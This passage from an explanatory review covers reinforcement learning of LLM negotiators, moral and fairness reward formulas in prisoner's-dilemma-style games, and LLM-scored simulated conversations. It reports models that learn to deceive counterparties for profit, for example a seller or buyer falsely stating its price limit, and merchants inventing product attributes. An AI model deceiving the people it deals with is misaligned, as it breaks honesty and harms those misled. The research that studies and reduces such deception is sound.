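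Miceli-Barone and colleagues first tested five models as they were, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The models reached a deal at least 97.5% of the time and split the surplus fairly evenly when both sides knew each other's price limits. When only one side knew both limits, that side's average honesty score was between 1.01 and 1.26. In a trial where neither side knew the other's limit, an Opus 4.7 seller whose limit for a loaf of bread was $1.32 claimed it could not go below $2.30.

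But the better-informed side got the worse deal, the opposite of what game theory predicts. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles and only the seller knew both sides' limits, the seller got 29% of the surplus and the buyer 70%. The researchers suggest that the uninformed side opened with an extreme offer and the informed side conceded towards it. So these models misled the other side before anyone trained them for profit, but didn't earn much by doing so.

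### What profit training changed

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model. For a buyer, the reward was its share of the surplus,

$$r = \frac{v_B - p}{v_B - v_S}$$

and for a seller the numerator was $p - v_S$. Failing to agree earned zero. In some runs only the buyer learned while the seller stayed fixed, in others only the seller learned, and in the rest one model learned both roles by playing against itself. The researchers used both GRPO and a close variant called CISPO.

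For each scenario, training ranked 16 negotiations by the trained agent's profit. The reward did not depend on whether the agent's messages were true. If a seller who exaggerates its costs gets $1.80 for the rice and an honest one gets $1.50, training favours the exaggeration.

The table shows each agent's changes under its training condition, where the agent knew both limits and its partner knew only its own. Price shifts are fractions of the surplus, so a shift of 0.45 would be 45 cents in the rice example.

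| Trained agent | Method | Shift in price | Change in honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 |

The price moved in the trained side's favour in every case. With the CISPO seller, the average price rose slightly above the buyer's limit. The buyer's average gain fell from 63% of the surplus to −3%, so the buyer would have done better to buy elsewhere. This harm is measured from the payoffs, so it doesn't depend on the judge.

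The harm may be partly due to a weak opponent, because the untrained model did little to protect its limit. In one published example, an untrained buyer offered its full limit in the first round. But the trained sellers also lost deals by asking too much. The deal rate fell by 13 percentage points with GRPO and 28 with CISPO, and every failed negotiation wasted the whole surplus.

In most conditions, joint training shifted the price towards the seller, although it might have led to an even split because the same model played both sides. When neither side knew the other's limit, the seller's honesty score fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO. Training agents on their own payoffs in repeated games also made them greedy, but they could still split the coins, whereas greed in price bargaining could prevent a deal altogether.

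Miceli-Barone and colleagues report that joint self-play reduced total welfare, the two sides' combined gains, by up to 0.14 of the surplus. In their detailed results, the 0.14 loss occurred when the jointly trained model played the seller against an untrained buyer. When it played both sides in the same condition, the loss was 0.08.

Training for profit has had a similar effect in marketing. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win simulated customers. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

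### Lying or just bargaining harder

The honesty scores are harder to interpret than the prices because the judge saw both the offers and the language, so some of the fall in honesty may reflect higher demands. In one example, an untrained seller asked $5.50 for a bag of salt and got an honesty score of 2. After joint training, the seller asked $7.00 in the same scenario, which was above the buyer's limit, and scored 0. Its opening message was as bland as before and made no claim about its costs. Miceli-Barone and colleagues describe the change as one in the offers rather than in the language.

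When CISPO trained only the buyer, the seller's honesty score still fell by 0.10 to 0.12 in the two conditions where the judge scored it, even though the seller's weights did not change. Evidently, a change in one agent's play can affect the other's rating. The trained buyer's score fell much more, by about 0.35, so the finding probably holds, but its exact size is uncertain.

The trained buyer's drop in honesty also depends on the training method. With raw profits instead of ranks, the drop halved to 0.18 with CISPO but stayed at 0.30 with GRPO.

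It is unclear how reliable LLM judges are in general, and the researchers report no comparison between these scores and human ratings. People may also disagree about what counts as dishonest here, because many consider bluffing about one's price limit a normal part of haggling.

The training results come from one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Longer reasoning might make a model's lies more effective, or it might lead the model to avoid excessive demands that would lose the deal. The games were also one-shot, with no memory of earlier negotiations, so reciprocity could not develop.

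### The case for a reward that a program can check

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) regard profit as a good training signal. They call it a verifiable reward because a program can compute it from the final price and the two limits.

They also argue that existing models poorly serve the people they bargain for. As buyers, they often give in within a few turns, reveal their limit or spend more than their budget. A follow-up study, *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), partly blames preference labels, because annotators tend to reward agreeable answers. Someone who sends an agent to buy a used car has a legitimate interest in a good price, so an agent that gives up the surplus to be pleasant fails that person.

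In the first study, they trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to buy products from a fixed copy of the same model, using 802 real listings from Amazon. With budget $B$, seller's cost $C$ and final price $P$, the reward was

$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}$$

The buyer received a reward of zero if there was no deal, and offering more than its budget ended the negotiation with a reward of −1. When the seller's cost was above the buyer's budget, any deal would lose the buyer money, so its best choice was to walk away.

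Liu and colleagues describe four phases of learning. The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, then went so low that sellers walked away. It next raised its offers enough to get deals, and finally lowered them again while using more persuasive language to keep the seller talking. On 128 products not seen in training, the buyer reached a deal 92% of the time, up from 73%. Its share of the surplus in completed deals rose from 24% to 84%, and it almost stopped exceeding its budget.

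This result is more favourable for cooperation than the one for Qwen3-8B. Each deal realises the whole surplus, so more deals mean larger total gains. But the seller's average gain fell from roughly 56% of the surplus to 15%, counting failed negotiations as zero.

In one of the published negotiations, the buyer had a budget of 56 dollars for a bottle of cologne that cost the seller 23.24 dollars. The buyer opened at 10 dollars, moved to 25 and then 30, and told the seller that it could go no higher, although it could have paid 26 dollars more. The seller accepted 30 dollars and kept 6.76 of the 32.76 dollars of surplus. The Nash solution would have been a price of 39.62 dollars. The measures that Liu and colleagues tracked in training covered profits, opening offers, deal rates and overspending, none of which would reflect the buyer's false claim.

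The trained buyer also took 70% of the surplus in deals with sellers whose prompts told them to beg for a better price, compared with 42% for GPT-5.4. The researchers treat giving in to such appeals as a weakness, which is reasonable if the begging is a tactic. But the reward is the same whether the seller is pretending or really needs the money, so the buyer has no reason to distinguish the two cases.

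Profit and efficiency are more closely aligned in the follow-up study, where one seller bargains with several buyers and has too few messages to question them all thoroughly. Suppose an item costs the seller 50 dollars. Selling it to a buyer who values it at 60 creates a surplus of 10, while selling it to one who values it at 90 creates a surplus of 40. A profit-seeking seller therefore has a reason to find the second buyer, and doing so increases the total surplus. How much of that surplus the buyer keeps still depends on the price they negotiate.

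Small differences in how a program computes profit can change an agent's incentives. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) rewards an agent for its share of the surplus, but gives zero both for a loss-making deal and for no deal. That part of the reward therefore gives the agent no reason to refuse a loss-making deal, unlike the rule Liu and colleagues used.

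Price is also an incomplete measure of what buyers want. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) asked 180 people to compare pairs of bargaining conversations and tested how well different measures predicted their choices, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A profit-based measure scored 0.68. A combined measure, which also counted how far the buyer moved the asking price and how well the purchase matched what the buyer wanted, scored 0.80, though it had an advantage because its weights were fitted to people's choices. Both measures assess the deal only from the buyer's side, so neither indicates whether it was fair to the seller.

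### Ways to keep a bargainer honest

Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that developers should change the reward, have a third party enforce honesty or train explicitly against deception before they deploy agents trained to haggle over a price. They tested none of these remedies. Other researchers have tried versions of third-party enforcement and training against deception, but not on such agents.

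Telling a model to be honest is not enough. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had LLM merchants write product listings in a simulated market. Although they were told to be truthful, the merchants invented product attributes under competitive pressure in 63% to 80% of listings, depending on the model.

The researchers then let the platform penalise merchants on the basis of customer complaints, since a real platform often can't check every claim. A merchant with reputation $r$, from 0 to 1, and complaint rate $D$ loses

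$$P = c\,(1 + \lambda r)\,\max(0,\; D - \tau)$$

from its reputation. The threshold $\tau$ protects honest sellers from the complaints that satisfied customers make by mistake. In the experiments it was about 0.075, and $\lambda$ was about 3.6. A merchant with a complaint rate of 5% therefore loses nothing. At 17.5%, the penalty is $0.10c$ for a merchant with no reputation and $0.46c$ for one with a perfect reputation. The rule is harsher on trusted merchants because customers scrutinise their claims less and so complain less often.

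Merchants made up far less when doing so lost them sales, but they also needed a note after each drop in their score prompting them to reconsider. Stating the penalty rule in advance did not produce the same self-correction. The test used prompted models and did not train them. The approach also depends on customers discovering false claims, such as a claim that a product is waterproof, but a buyer who is told a false price limit may never find a reason to complain.

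Training against deception has had some success in a related task. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to persuade a buyer to visit a house. They used an LLM to report the buyer's beliefs about the house, and measured how far those beliefs moved away from the truth during the conversation. Across 60 conversations from four tasks, this measure correlated with human ratings of deception at 0.79, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements.

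| Model or training | Task reward | Movement away from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Reward for the task only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Reward for the task and for low deception | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Reward for low deception only | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The task reward fell in the last row, which used a reinforcement learning method called PPO. Honesty is probably not the cause, because the reward fell just as far when researchers trained the model for the task alone. Imitating filtered conversations reduced deception considerably and left the task reward unchanged. However, the results varied widely between conversations, and the task involved no haggling.

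The same measure might suit price bargaining, because it compares the listener's beliefs before and after the conversation. A seller who keeps quiet about its limit would receive little or no penalty, since the buyer's beliefs stay roughly the same, while a seller who claims a false limit would be penalized if the buyer believed it. A developer could add this penalty to the profit reward, but nobody appears to have tested whether the two would work together in a negotiation.

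### Rewarding the product of gains

Honesty alone wouldn't guarantee a fair price, since a seller can truthfully refuse to go below 1.90 dollars. Rewarding the product of the parties' gains would directly address how those gains are split. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) uses this product to calculate the best outcome for a group, because it prevents any player from getting nothing. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) uses it to assess finished deals. In 160 negotiation tasks, Claude reached a deal close to the maximum total gain 21.2% of the time, but only 8.5% of its outcomes were both efficient and fair. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 14.5% and 8.1%.

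No published study appears to have trained a language-model bargainer on the product of both sides' gains. The closest is *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), which scales an agent's reward against a reference deal that is efficient and leaves neither side preferring the other's share. The reference deal adds a standard of fairness, but the reward still measures the agent's own result.

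Unlike the sum, the product would give an agent a reason to resist a bad offer. A rice buyer trained on the product would prefer a price of 1.50 dollars to 1.80, while one trained on the sum would be indifferent. But the first buyer could still give in to an ultimatum, because accepting a price of 1.99 dollars would earn it a reward of about 0.01, and walking away would earn it zero. A seller trained on profit could learn to exploit this.

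Simply multiplying the two sides' gains also gives the wrong reward when no price benefits both. Suppose the buyer's limit is $1.00 and the seller's is $2.00. If they trade at $1.50, each loses $0.50, and the product of the two losses is +0.25, the same as for the fairest deal in the original example. To avoid this, the reward would have to count the product only when both sides gain.

The calculation also needs both the buyer's and the seller's limits. These are available in a simulator, but in a real marketplace the buyer and seller would have to report them, and their answers would affect the reward. If the rice buyer reported a limit of 1.60 dollars instead of 2.00, the supposedly fair price would fall from 1.50 to 1.30.

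## Moral and fairness formulas applied to game payoffs

The product of gains is one of several formulas that turn two players' payoffs into a moral or fairness score. Others come from moral philosophy and from economists' models of why people share. A developer can use such a formula as a reward, or compute the choices it favours and train a model to imitate them. Either way, the standard is explicit, so anyone can work out what a perfectly trained agent would do and compare the real agent's behaviour with it.

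### What the formulas recommend

Several of these formulas lead to different choices in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, where players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. An agent that counts only its own points always defects.

The utilitarian formula adds the two payoffs. Cooperating gives a total of 6 against a cooperator and 4 against a defector, while defecting gives 4 and 2. Cooperating is therefore a dominant strategy, better by 2 points whatever the other player does. This is also why Piche and colleagues' summed-payoff agents were easy to exploit.

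In 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes:

$$u = \pi_{\text{own}} - \alpha \max(0,\ \pi_{\text{other}} - \pi_{\text{own}}) - \beta \max(0,\ \pi_{\text{own}} - \pi_{\text{other}})$$

The agent starts from its own payoff $\pi_{\text{own}}$. It loses $\alpha$, known as envy, for each point it is behind, and $\beta$, known as guilt, for each point it is ahead. Against a cooperator, cooperating gives 3 with nothing to deduct. Defecting gives 4 but puts the agent 4 points ahead, so it is worth $4 - 4\beta$. Cooperating is better when

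$$3 > 4 - 4\beta, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \beta > \tfrac{1}{4}$$

Against a defector, cooperating gives the agent 0 and puts it 4 points behind, so it is worth $-4\alpha$. If the agent defects, both players get 1, so defecting is worth 1. Since the envy weight $\alpha$ is not negative, the agent defects, however strong its guilt.

Both players move at once, so an inequity-averse agent has to guess what its partner will do. If $\beta$ is above 1/4 and the agent expects cooperation with probability $p$, it should cooperate when

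$$p > \frac{1 + 4\alpha}{4\alpha + 4\beta}$$

With guilt of 0.5 and no envy, $p$ must exceed 50%. If envy is also 0.5, $p$ must exceed 75%. Two such agents can get stuck in mutual defection, where the payoffs are equal, so the formula deducts nothing.

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, also economists, proposed a different kind of agent in 2013, which they called *homo moralis*. It partly values what it would get if its partner made the same choice, an idea they took from Kant's principle that one should act only on rules that everyone could follow. If $\pi(a,b)$ is the agent's payoff when it plays $a$ and its partner plays $b$, and $\kappa$ is the moral weight, then

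$$u = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(a,b) + \kappa\,\pi(a,a)$$

Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth $3(1-\kappa) + 3\kappa = 3$ and defecting is worth $4(1-\kappa) + \kappa = 4 - 3\kappa$, so cooperating is better when $\kappa > 1/3$. Against a defector, cooperating is worth $0(1-\kappa) + 3\kappa = 3\kappa$ and defecting is worth $(1-\kappa) + \kappa = 1$, so cooperating is again better when $\kappa > 1/3$.

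| Formula | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Defect | Defect |
| Summed payoff | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Inequity aversion, guilt above 1/4 | Cooperate | Defect |
| *Homo moralis*, moral weight above 1/3 | Cooperate | Cooperate |

A *homo moralis* above the threshold gives no weight to its partner's payoff, but it is as easy to exploit in this game as a utilitarian.

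### Four rewards for one small model

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used this payoff table to train Gemma2-2b-it, an open model with about two billion parameters. They compared selfish, utilitarian, deontological and mixed rewards. The deontological reward depended on whether the model followed a rule against defecting on a partner who had cooperated in the previous round, regardless of the results.

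| Reward | Score for one round | Best move after partner cooperated | Best move after partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Own payoff | Defect | Defect |
| Deontological | −3 for breaking the rule, otherwise 0 | Cooperate | Either |
| Utilitarian | Own payoff plus partner's payoff | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Mixed | Own payoff, minus 3 for breaking the rule | Cooperate | Defect |

The last two columns follow from the scores. Defecting gains 1 point in any round, so under the mixed reward any penalty above 1 deters it after a partner has cooperated. After a partner has defected, there is no penalty, so defecting again gives the higher reward. The mixed reward therefore makes tit-for-tat the best policy for a single round.

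The prompt showed the payoffs and each player's last move, labelled the moves "action1" and "action2", and included an instruction to score as many points as possible. Any output other than those two labels earned −6. The wording stayed the same for all four rewards, so in moral training the model had to learn to act against that instruction. The model trained for 1,000 episodes, either against a fixed tit-for-tat program or against a second model that was also learning. The researchers also tried partners that moved at random, always cooperated or always defected.

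The selfish reward produced constant defection against tit-for-tat. Even a selfish player would do better by always cooperating, which earns 3 points a round, while constant defection earns 1 after the first round. The training seems to have credited each move only with the points from its own round, unlike Piche and colleagues' method, which also counted later rounds. Any cooperation under the other rewards therefore came from their formulas, not from the prospect of retaliation.

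The deontological model almost never defected against a cooperator. During training it also learned to cooperate in general, although its reward was the same for either move after its opponent defected. The utilitarian model reached mutual cooperation. The mixed model cooperated about half the time and avoided defecting against a cooperator, as two tit-for-tat players would on average from random starting positions. When two models learned together, the utilitarian and mixed ones defected slightly more often.

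Tennant and colleagues also tested whether moral training could undo selfish training. They trained models on the selfish reward for 500 episodes and then switched to a deontological or utilitarian reward for another 500. Cooperation recovered during the second half, but not to the level of models trained only on a moral reward. In later tests, though, the two groups played similarly.

These averages cover five runs for each reward. They exclude up to a sixth of early runs, in which the model never produced a permitted label. An untrained model given moral instructions in its prompt also failed to produce the labels, so the study can't show whether training works better than prompting.

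### Four other games, and the trouble with labels

The researchers next had the trained models play four games with different payoffs against a partner that moved at random. They measured moral regret, the gap between the best available moral score and the model's score. The deontological model had very little regret by its own standard in all four games. It now mostly defected after its partner defected, which its rule allows.

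The utilitarian model cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs. In one game, each player gets 1 if both choose the move labelled as cooperation, 4 if both choose defection, and nothing if their moves differ. Against a random partner, defecting gives an expected combined payoff of 4 and cooperating gives 1, so a utilitarian should defect. The model still cooperated, because it had learned the move that maximises the combined payoff in the prisoner's dilemma rather than the general goal of maximising it.

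The two moral standards can also conflict, as they do in Chicken. With the payoffs used here, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Defecting against a cooperator raises the total payoff from 4 to 5, so the utilitarian formula favours it even though the deontological rule forbids it.

The new games used the labels "action3" and "action4", but cooperation still had the lower number. When Tennant and colleagues kept the training labels and swapped their meanings, the selfish model looked very moral and the moral models looked worse, because they stuck to the labels they had learned. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table also made the selfish model appear more cooperative than the moral ones. A habit of choosing the first label would explain the utilitarian model's results in all five games, but not those of the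 deontological model, whose choice depended on its partner's last move.

The training had less effect when prompts described the choice in ordinary language. One prompt replaced the payoffs with a choice between cleaning the house with a flatmate and waiting for the flatmate to clean alone. The models' choices moved closer to random, though they still leaned in the direction of their training.

### Imitating computed choices

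Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) used formulas to write training examples rather than to compute rewards in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. A strategy consists of an opening move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection.

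For each of 400 random sets of payoffs, a program computed the best strategy for a self-interested agent and wrote out the calculation. It did the same for a *homo moralis* with a moral weight of 0.5, using a separate 400 sets. Both agents assumed that partners would cooperate 33% of the time when moving first, 28% of the time in response to cooperation and 11% of the time in response to defection. These were the average rates that human players had reported expecting of each other.

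In one published example, mutual cooperation pays 81 each and mutual defection 38 each, while a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator 34. When replying, the self-interested agent always defects, since 90 beats 81 and 38 beats 34. When opening, it compares

$$0.28 \times 81 + 0.72 \times 34 = 47.16 \quad\text{with}\quad 0.11 \times 90 + 0.89 \times 38 = 43.72$$

and cooperates, because a fair number of partners will return the favour.

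The moral agent opens the same way but also returns cooperation. This lowers its expected payoff by about 1.5 points compared with the selfish strategy. But if both players followed its strategy, each would get 81, whereas two players following the selfish one would get 34 and 90, an average of 62. The moral agent still answers defection with defection, because if everyone played as it does, nobody would open by defecting, so its planned reply to defection doesn't change the moral term. A *homo moralis* that can see its partner's move is therefore harder to exploit than one that must move at the same time.

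The table shows how often each agent cooperated over six sets of payoffs.

| Agent | When opening | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Self-interested version | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Moral version | 98% | 89% | 6% |

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o cooperated at about the same rate whatever the payoffs, and it still did not respond to them properly when the prompt described it as self-interested or moral. This may be specific to GPT-4o, since OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini behaved almost like self-interested agents without any fine-tuning.

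The moral version did respond to payoffs, returning cooperation only 32% of the time when mutual cooperation paid 45 each and the unequal outcome paid 90 and 10. This fits the formula, because two players who cooperate when moving first and defect when moving second would each average 50 across the two roles, compared with 45 from mutual cooperation. Under the formula, exploiting a cooperator can therefore be the moral choice if each player is equally likely to be the exploiter.

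The self-interested version made a clearer mistake by always opening with cooperation, even when its stated beliefs made defection more profitable. Lu and colleagues suspect this happened because they deliberately included many training cases where a selfish agent should open with cooperation.

They fitted a single model of envy, guilt and moral weight to the agents' behaviour. The moral version's fitted moral weight was 0.41, close to the target of 0.5, but its guilt was 0.44 when the target was zero. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's guilt was 0.61, compared with 0.24 for human players. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have added a moral preference without fully removing the guilt that GPT-4o already had.

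### Outside the training game

The same fine-tuned models played two games they had not trained on. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes an equal or unequal split and the other accepts or rejects it. With the most unequal offer, accepting earned 15 points and rejecting earned 10. Both self-interest and the *homo moralis* formula favour accepting, but the self-interested version never accepted this offer and the moral version accepted it 2% of the time. As proposer, the moral version always offered an equal split, although Lu and colleagues note that a Kantian proposer would choose the unequal one. The moral version's behaviour therefore does not follow from the formula used to train it, even if it looks fair.

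They also asked about self-driving cars that must sacrifice either their passengers or a larger number of pedestrians. All versions favoured saving more lives. On a scale from 0 to 100, the self-interested version's willingness to buy a car that would do so was 87.5 when the fellow passenger was a co-worker and 20 when it was a family member. The moral version gave 67 and 66, which the researchers take as a sign of impartiality. But GPT-4o gave 71 and 66 without moral training, so the fine-tuning added little here. The self-interested version also had no interest in a car that protected its passengers when travelling with family, which is hard to reconcile with self-interest.

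The most informative test was a market in which two sellers repeatedly set prices. The competitive price was 1.47, and the price that maximised their joint profit was 1.93. The table gives the average price that pairs of identical agents set over the last 20 of 300 rounds.

| Pair of sellers | Prompt stressing long-run profit | Prompt stressing competition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
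| Self-interested versions | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral versions | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The moral sellers charged least under both prompts. Lu and colleagues regard prices below the competitive level as consistent with a Kantian preference for what everyone could do. Their own formula points the other way. A seller who imagines its rival charging the same price will see a higher profit as that common price rises towards 1.93. In this market, two *homo moralis* sellers would settle on the price $p$ at which

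$$4(p-1)\big[1-(1+\kappa)s\big] = 1, \qquad s = \frac{e^{8-4p}}{2e^{8-4p}+1}$$

where $s$ is each seller's share of demand. A moral weight of zero gives 1.47, a weight of 1 gives 1.93, and the weight of 0.5 used in training gives about 1.71. The moral sellers should therefore have charged more than the competitive price under either prompt. Their lower prices were good for customers, but the formula is an unlikely cause. With three runs for each pair and prompt, chance differences between runs are also possible.

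Lu and colleagues also report that the fine-tuning improved resistance to harmful requests and reduced bias on standard safety tests, with little change in factual accuracy. The payoff formulas would not predict these improvements. Practice in step-by-step reasoning may have helped, but the tests do not separate its effect from that of the moral content.

### Altruism and fairness in the same reward

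A reward can also combine concern for the other player with concern for equality. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, tested such a reward, AFP, on small neural networks that move around a grid. They trained no language models. For two agents with positive rewards, the formula is

$$u = \big(a\,R_{\text{own}}^{\,\rho} + (1-a)\,R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}$$

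$R$ is the total reward an agent receives from that point on, with later rewards discounted. The coefficient $a$ sets how selfish the agent is, and $\rho$ sets how heavily the formula penalises unequal results. At $\rho = 1$ the formula is an ordinary weighted sum, and lower values increase the penalty.

In the game Cleanup, agents earn rewards by picking apples, but the apples stop growing if nobody cleans a nearby river, and cleaning earns nothing. The researchers made the task harder by having half of all cleaning attempts fail. They compared AFP with three rewards: each agent's own payoff, the agents' summed payoff, and a version of Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion. Equality is scored from 0, where one agent gets or does everything, to 1.

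| Reward | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Total reward per step | Equality of rewards | Equality of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Summed payoff | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| AFP | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The summed reward produced the least equal outcome. One agent did all the cleaning while the other collected almost all the apples, and because both were rewarded for the total, neither had a reason to switch roles. Inequity aversion spread the apples more evenly, mainly because the agent that did not clean left some for the other, but it did little to get both agents cleaning.

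AFP's advantage over inequity aversion may not be due to the formula alone, since two other differences would also favour AFP. The AFP agents took future rewards into account, while the inequity-averse agents reacted to rewards already received. Wei and colleagues also tuned $a$ and $\rho$ for each game, but they describe no such tuning for the envy and guilt parameters.

Varying the coefficients helped separate the two motives. More altruism led to more cleaning, though equality fell sharply when agents cared almost entirely about each other's rewards. More concern for fairness made both rewards and work more equal but left total cleaning about the same.

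In Harvest, where picking too many apples stops them from growing back, selfish agents had an equality score of 0.99, slightly above AFP's 0.96. But together they had exhausted the orchard, and their total reward was about a third lower than AFP's. This comparison used a single random seed, but it illustrates that agents can score high on equality while failing to cooperate.

### Who chooses the numbers

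Formulas are attractive partly because they require little computing power or data. Tennant and colleagues trained each model on a single graphics processor, and Lu and colleagues needed 400 synthetic examples per agent. Neither team had to collect new judgements from annotators. A formula can also be inspected directly, unlike a learned reward model. Researchers can recognise the ultimatum offers and market prices as unexpected only because the formula gives a definite answer to compare them with.

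Stating a moral norm in the prompt would take even less work, but it is unreliable. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found that LLM agents often failed to act on an explicit moral context, particularly when doing so would lose them points.

Someone still has to choose an explicit formula and set its weights, and small changes can reverse which action it favors. Applied to the prisoner's dilemma, AFP with the Cleanup settings ($a = 0.3$, $\rho = 0.2$) values cooperating with a defector at 0.67 and mutual defection at 1, so the agent defects. With the Harvest setting of $\rho = 0.6$, cooperating with a defector is worth 2.2, so the agent cooperates. The agent's choice switches at a $\rho$ of about 0.26, and no moral theory determines whether $\rho$ should be above or below that. Wei and colleagues chose their settings based on performance in each game.

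Some moral views are also harder to turn into a reward. *MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning to shift a model towards utilitarian or deontological reasoning on unfamiliar dilemmas, but had less success with virtue ethics, which concerns a person's character more than particular acts or results.

Formulas that add or compare payoffs assume that a point is worth the same to both players. Suppose each point matters $k$ times as much to player B as to player A. If A cooperates, the total is $3 + 3k$ when B cooperates and $4k$ when B defects. Under the utilitarian formula, B should therefore exploit A when $k$ is above 3. Inequity aversion has the same problem, since 3 points each would no longer be an equal outcome. The Nash product avoids this problem because rescaling either player's payoffs doesn't change which outcome maximizes it. *Homo moralis* also avoids it in symmetric games,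 since it uses only the agent's own payoff, but it assumes that the two players could swap places, which an employer and an employee can't easily do.

None of these formulas includes effects on people outside the payoff table, such as the rival shopkeepers' customers. In the pricing game, the utilitarian total for the two sellers is highest when both charge 1.93. Their joint profit rises from 44.6 at the competitive price to 67.5, while sales fall from about 94 units to 73 and the remaining customers pay more. The deontological rule would also protect the cartel if "cooperating" means keeping prices high, because it forbids undercutting a rival who has done so. Adding customers to the utilitarian total would change which price maximizes it, but someone would have to think of including them and estimate their losses.

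### Combining fixed and learned rewards

*Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment* (2023) argues that popular methods lie at two extremes, using either explicit rules or values learned entirely from data, and that developers should combine them. In *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) suggest a more specific combination, in which fixed moral rewards provide a transparent foundation and a learned reward model reflects the moral preferences of particular users. They concede that the fixed rewards are simple and can't adapt to users with different values.

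This is a position paper, so how to combine the two remains open. The simplest way would be to add them:

$$r = r_{\text{learned}} + w\,r_{\text{moral}}$$

Learned scores and game points have no natural shared unit, so the choice of the weight $w$ matters a lot. Suppose the learned model scores a rule-breaking action 0.41 higher than an alternative that keeps the rule. With Tennant and colleagues' penalty of 3, a weight of 1 puts the rule-keeping action ahead by 2.59, while a weight of 0.1 leaves the rule-breaking action ahead by 0.11. A developer who wants the rule to hold whatever users prefer would need to impose it as a constraint instead of adding it to the score.

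Both designs also need a way to tell when an agent has broken the rule. When a user asks for advice about a quarrel with his sister, answers aren't labeled as cooperation or defection, so a person or another model has to judge how an answer affects him and his sister.

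## Simulated conversations scored by a language model

Language models can both simulate conversations and score them, so no one has to label the data by hand. Two copies of a model play people with different aims, another model scores how each of them did, and the scores become training data. The scoring model reads the whole transcript, so it also sees how the other party responded, unlike an annotator who reads only one person's account of a quarrel.

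Stable Alignment (2023) was an early method of this kind. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes how a model drafted an answer, other LLM agents in a simulated society commented on it, and the model revised its draft. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024) divides the method into imitation, self-criticism and realignment. In *SOTOPIA-RL* (2025), Yu, Qi and colleagues trained a reward model on whole conversations between characters whose aims may conflict.

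### Two characters with private goals

The conversations take place in Sotopia, a text-based environment. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (*SOTOPIA*, 2023) used GPT-4 to write 90 scenarios and 40 characters, and checked the scenarios by hand. Each agent plays a character with an occupation, a personality and a secret, and has a goal that its partner can't see. In one scenario, a man is selling an antique chair for 100 dollars. The buyer's goal is to pay 80 and the seller's is to get 90.

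The agents alternate for up to 20 turns, and on each turn an agent can speak, gesture, act or leave. An LLM judge then scores each agent on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge rates |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0 to 10 | How far the agent achieved its private goal |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the tie between the characters improved or suffered |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | How much new and important information the agent gained |
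| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in character |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Whether it kept its secrets |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke norms or laws |
| Material benefit | −5 to 5 | What it gained or lost financially |

### From a finished conversation to a reward

Yu and colleagues began with conversations that GPT-4o had held with itself. A score for the whole conversation gives little indication of which remarks helped, so they had GPT-4o reread each transcript and rate how much every utterance contributed to the result. If $G$ is the score for the conversation $\tau$ and $A$ is the contribution of utterance $a_t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, then the utterance receives

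$$r_t = G \cdot A(a_t, \tau)$$

They did this for goal, relationship and knowledge. On each dimension, they rescaled the values so that the lowest, $m$, became 0 and the highest, $M$, became 1. The final reward is the average of the three rescaled values:

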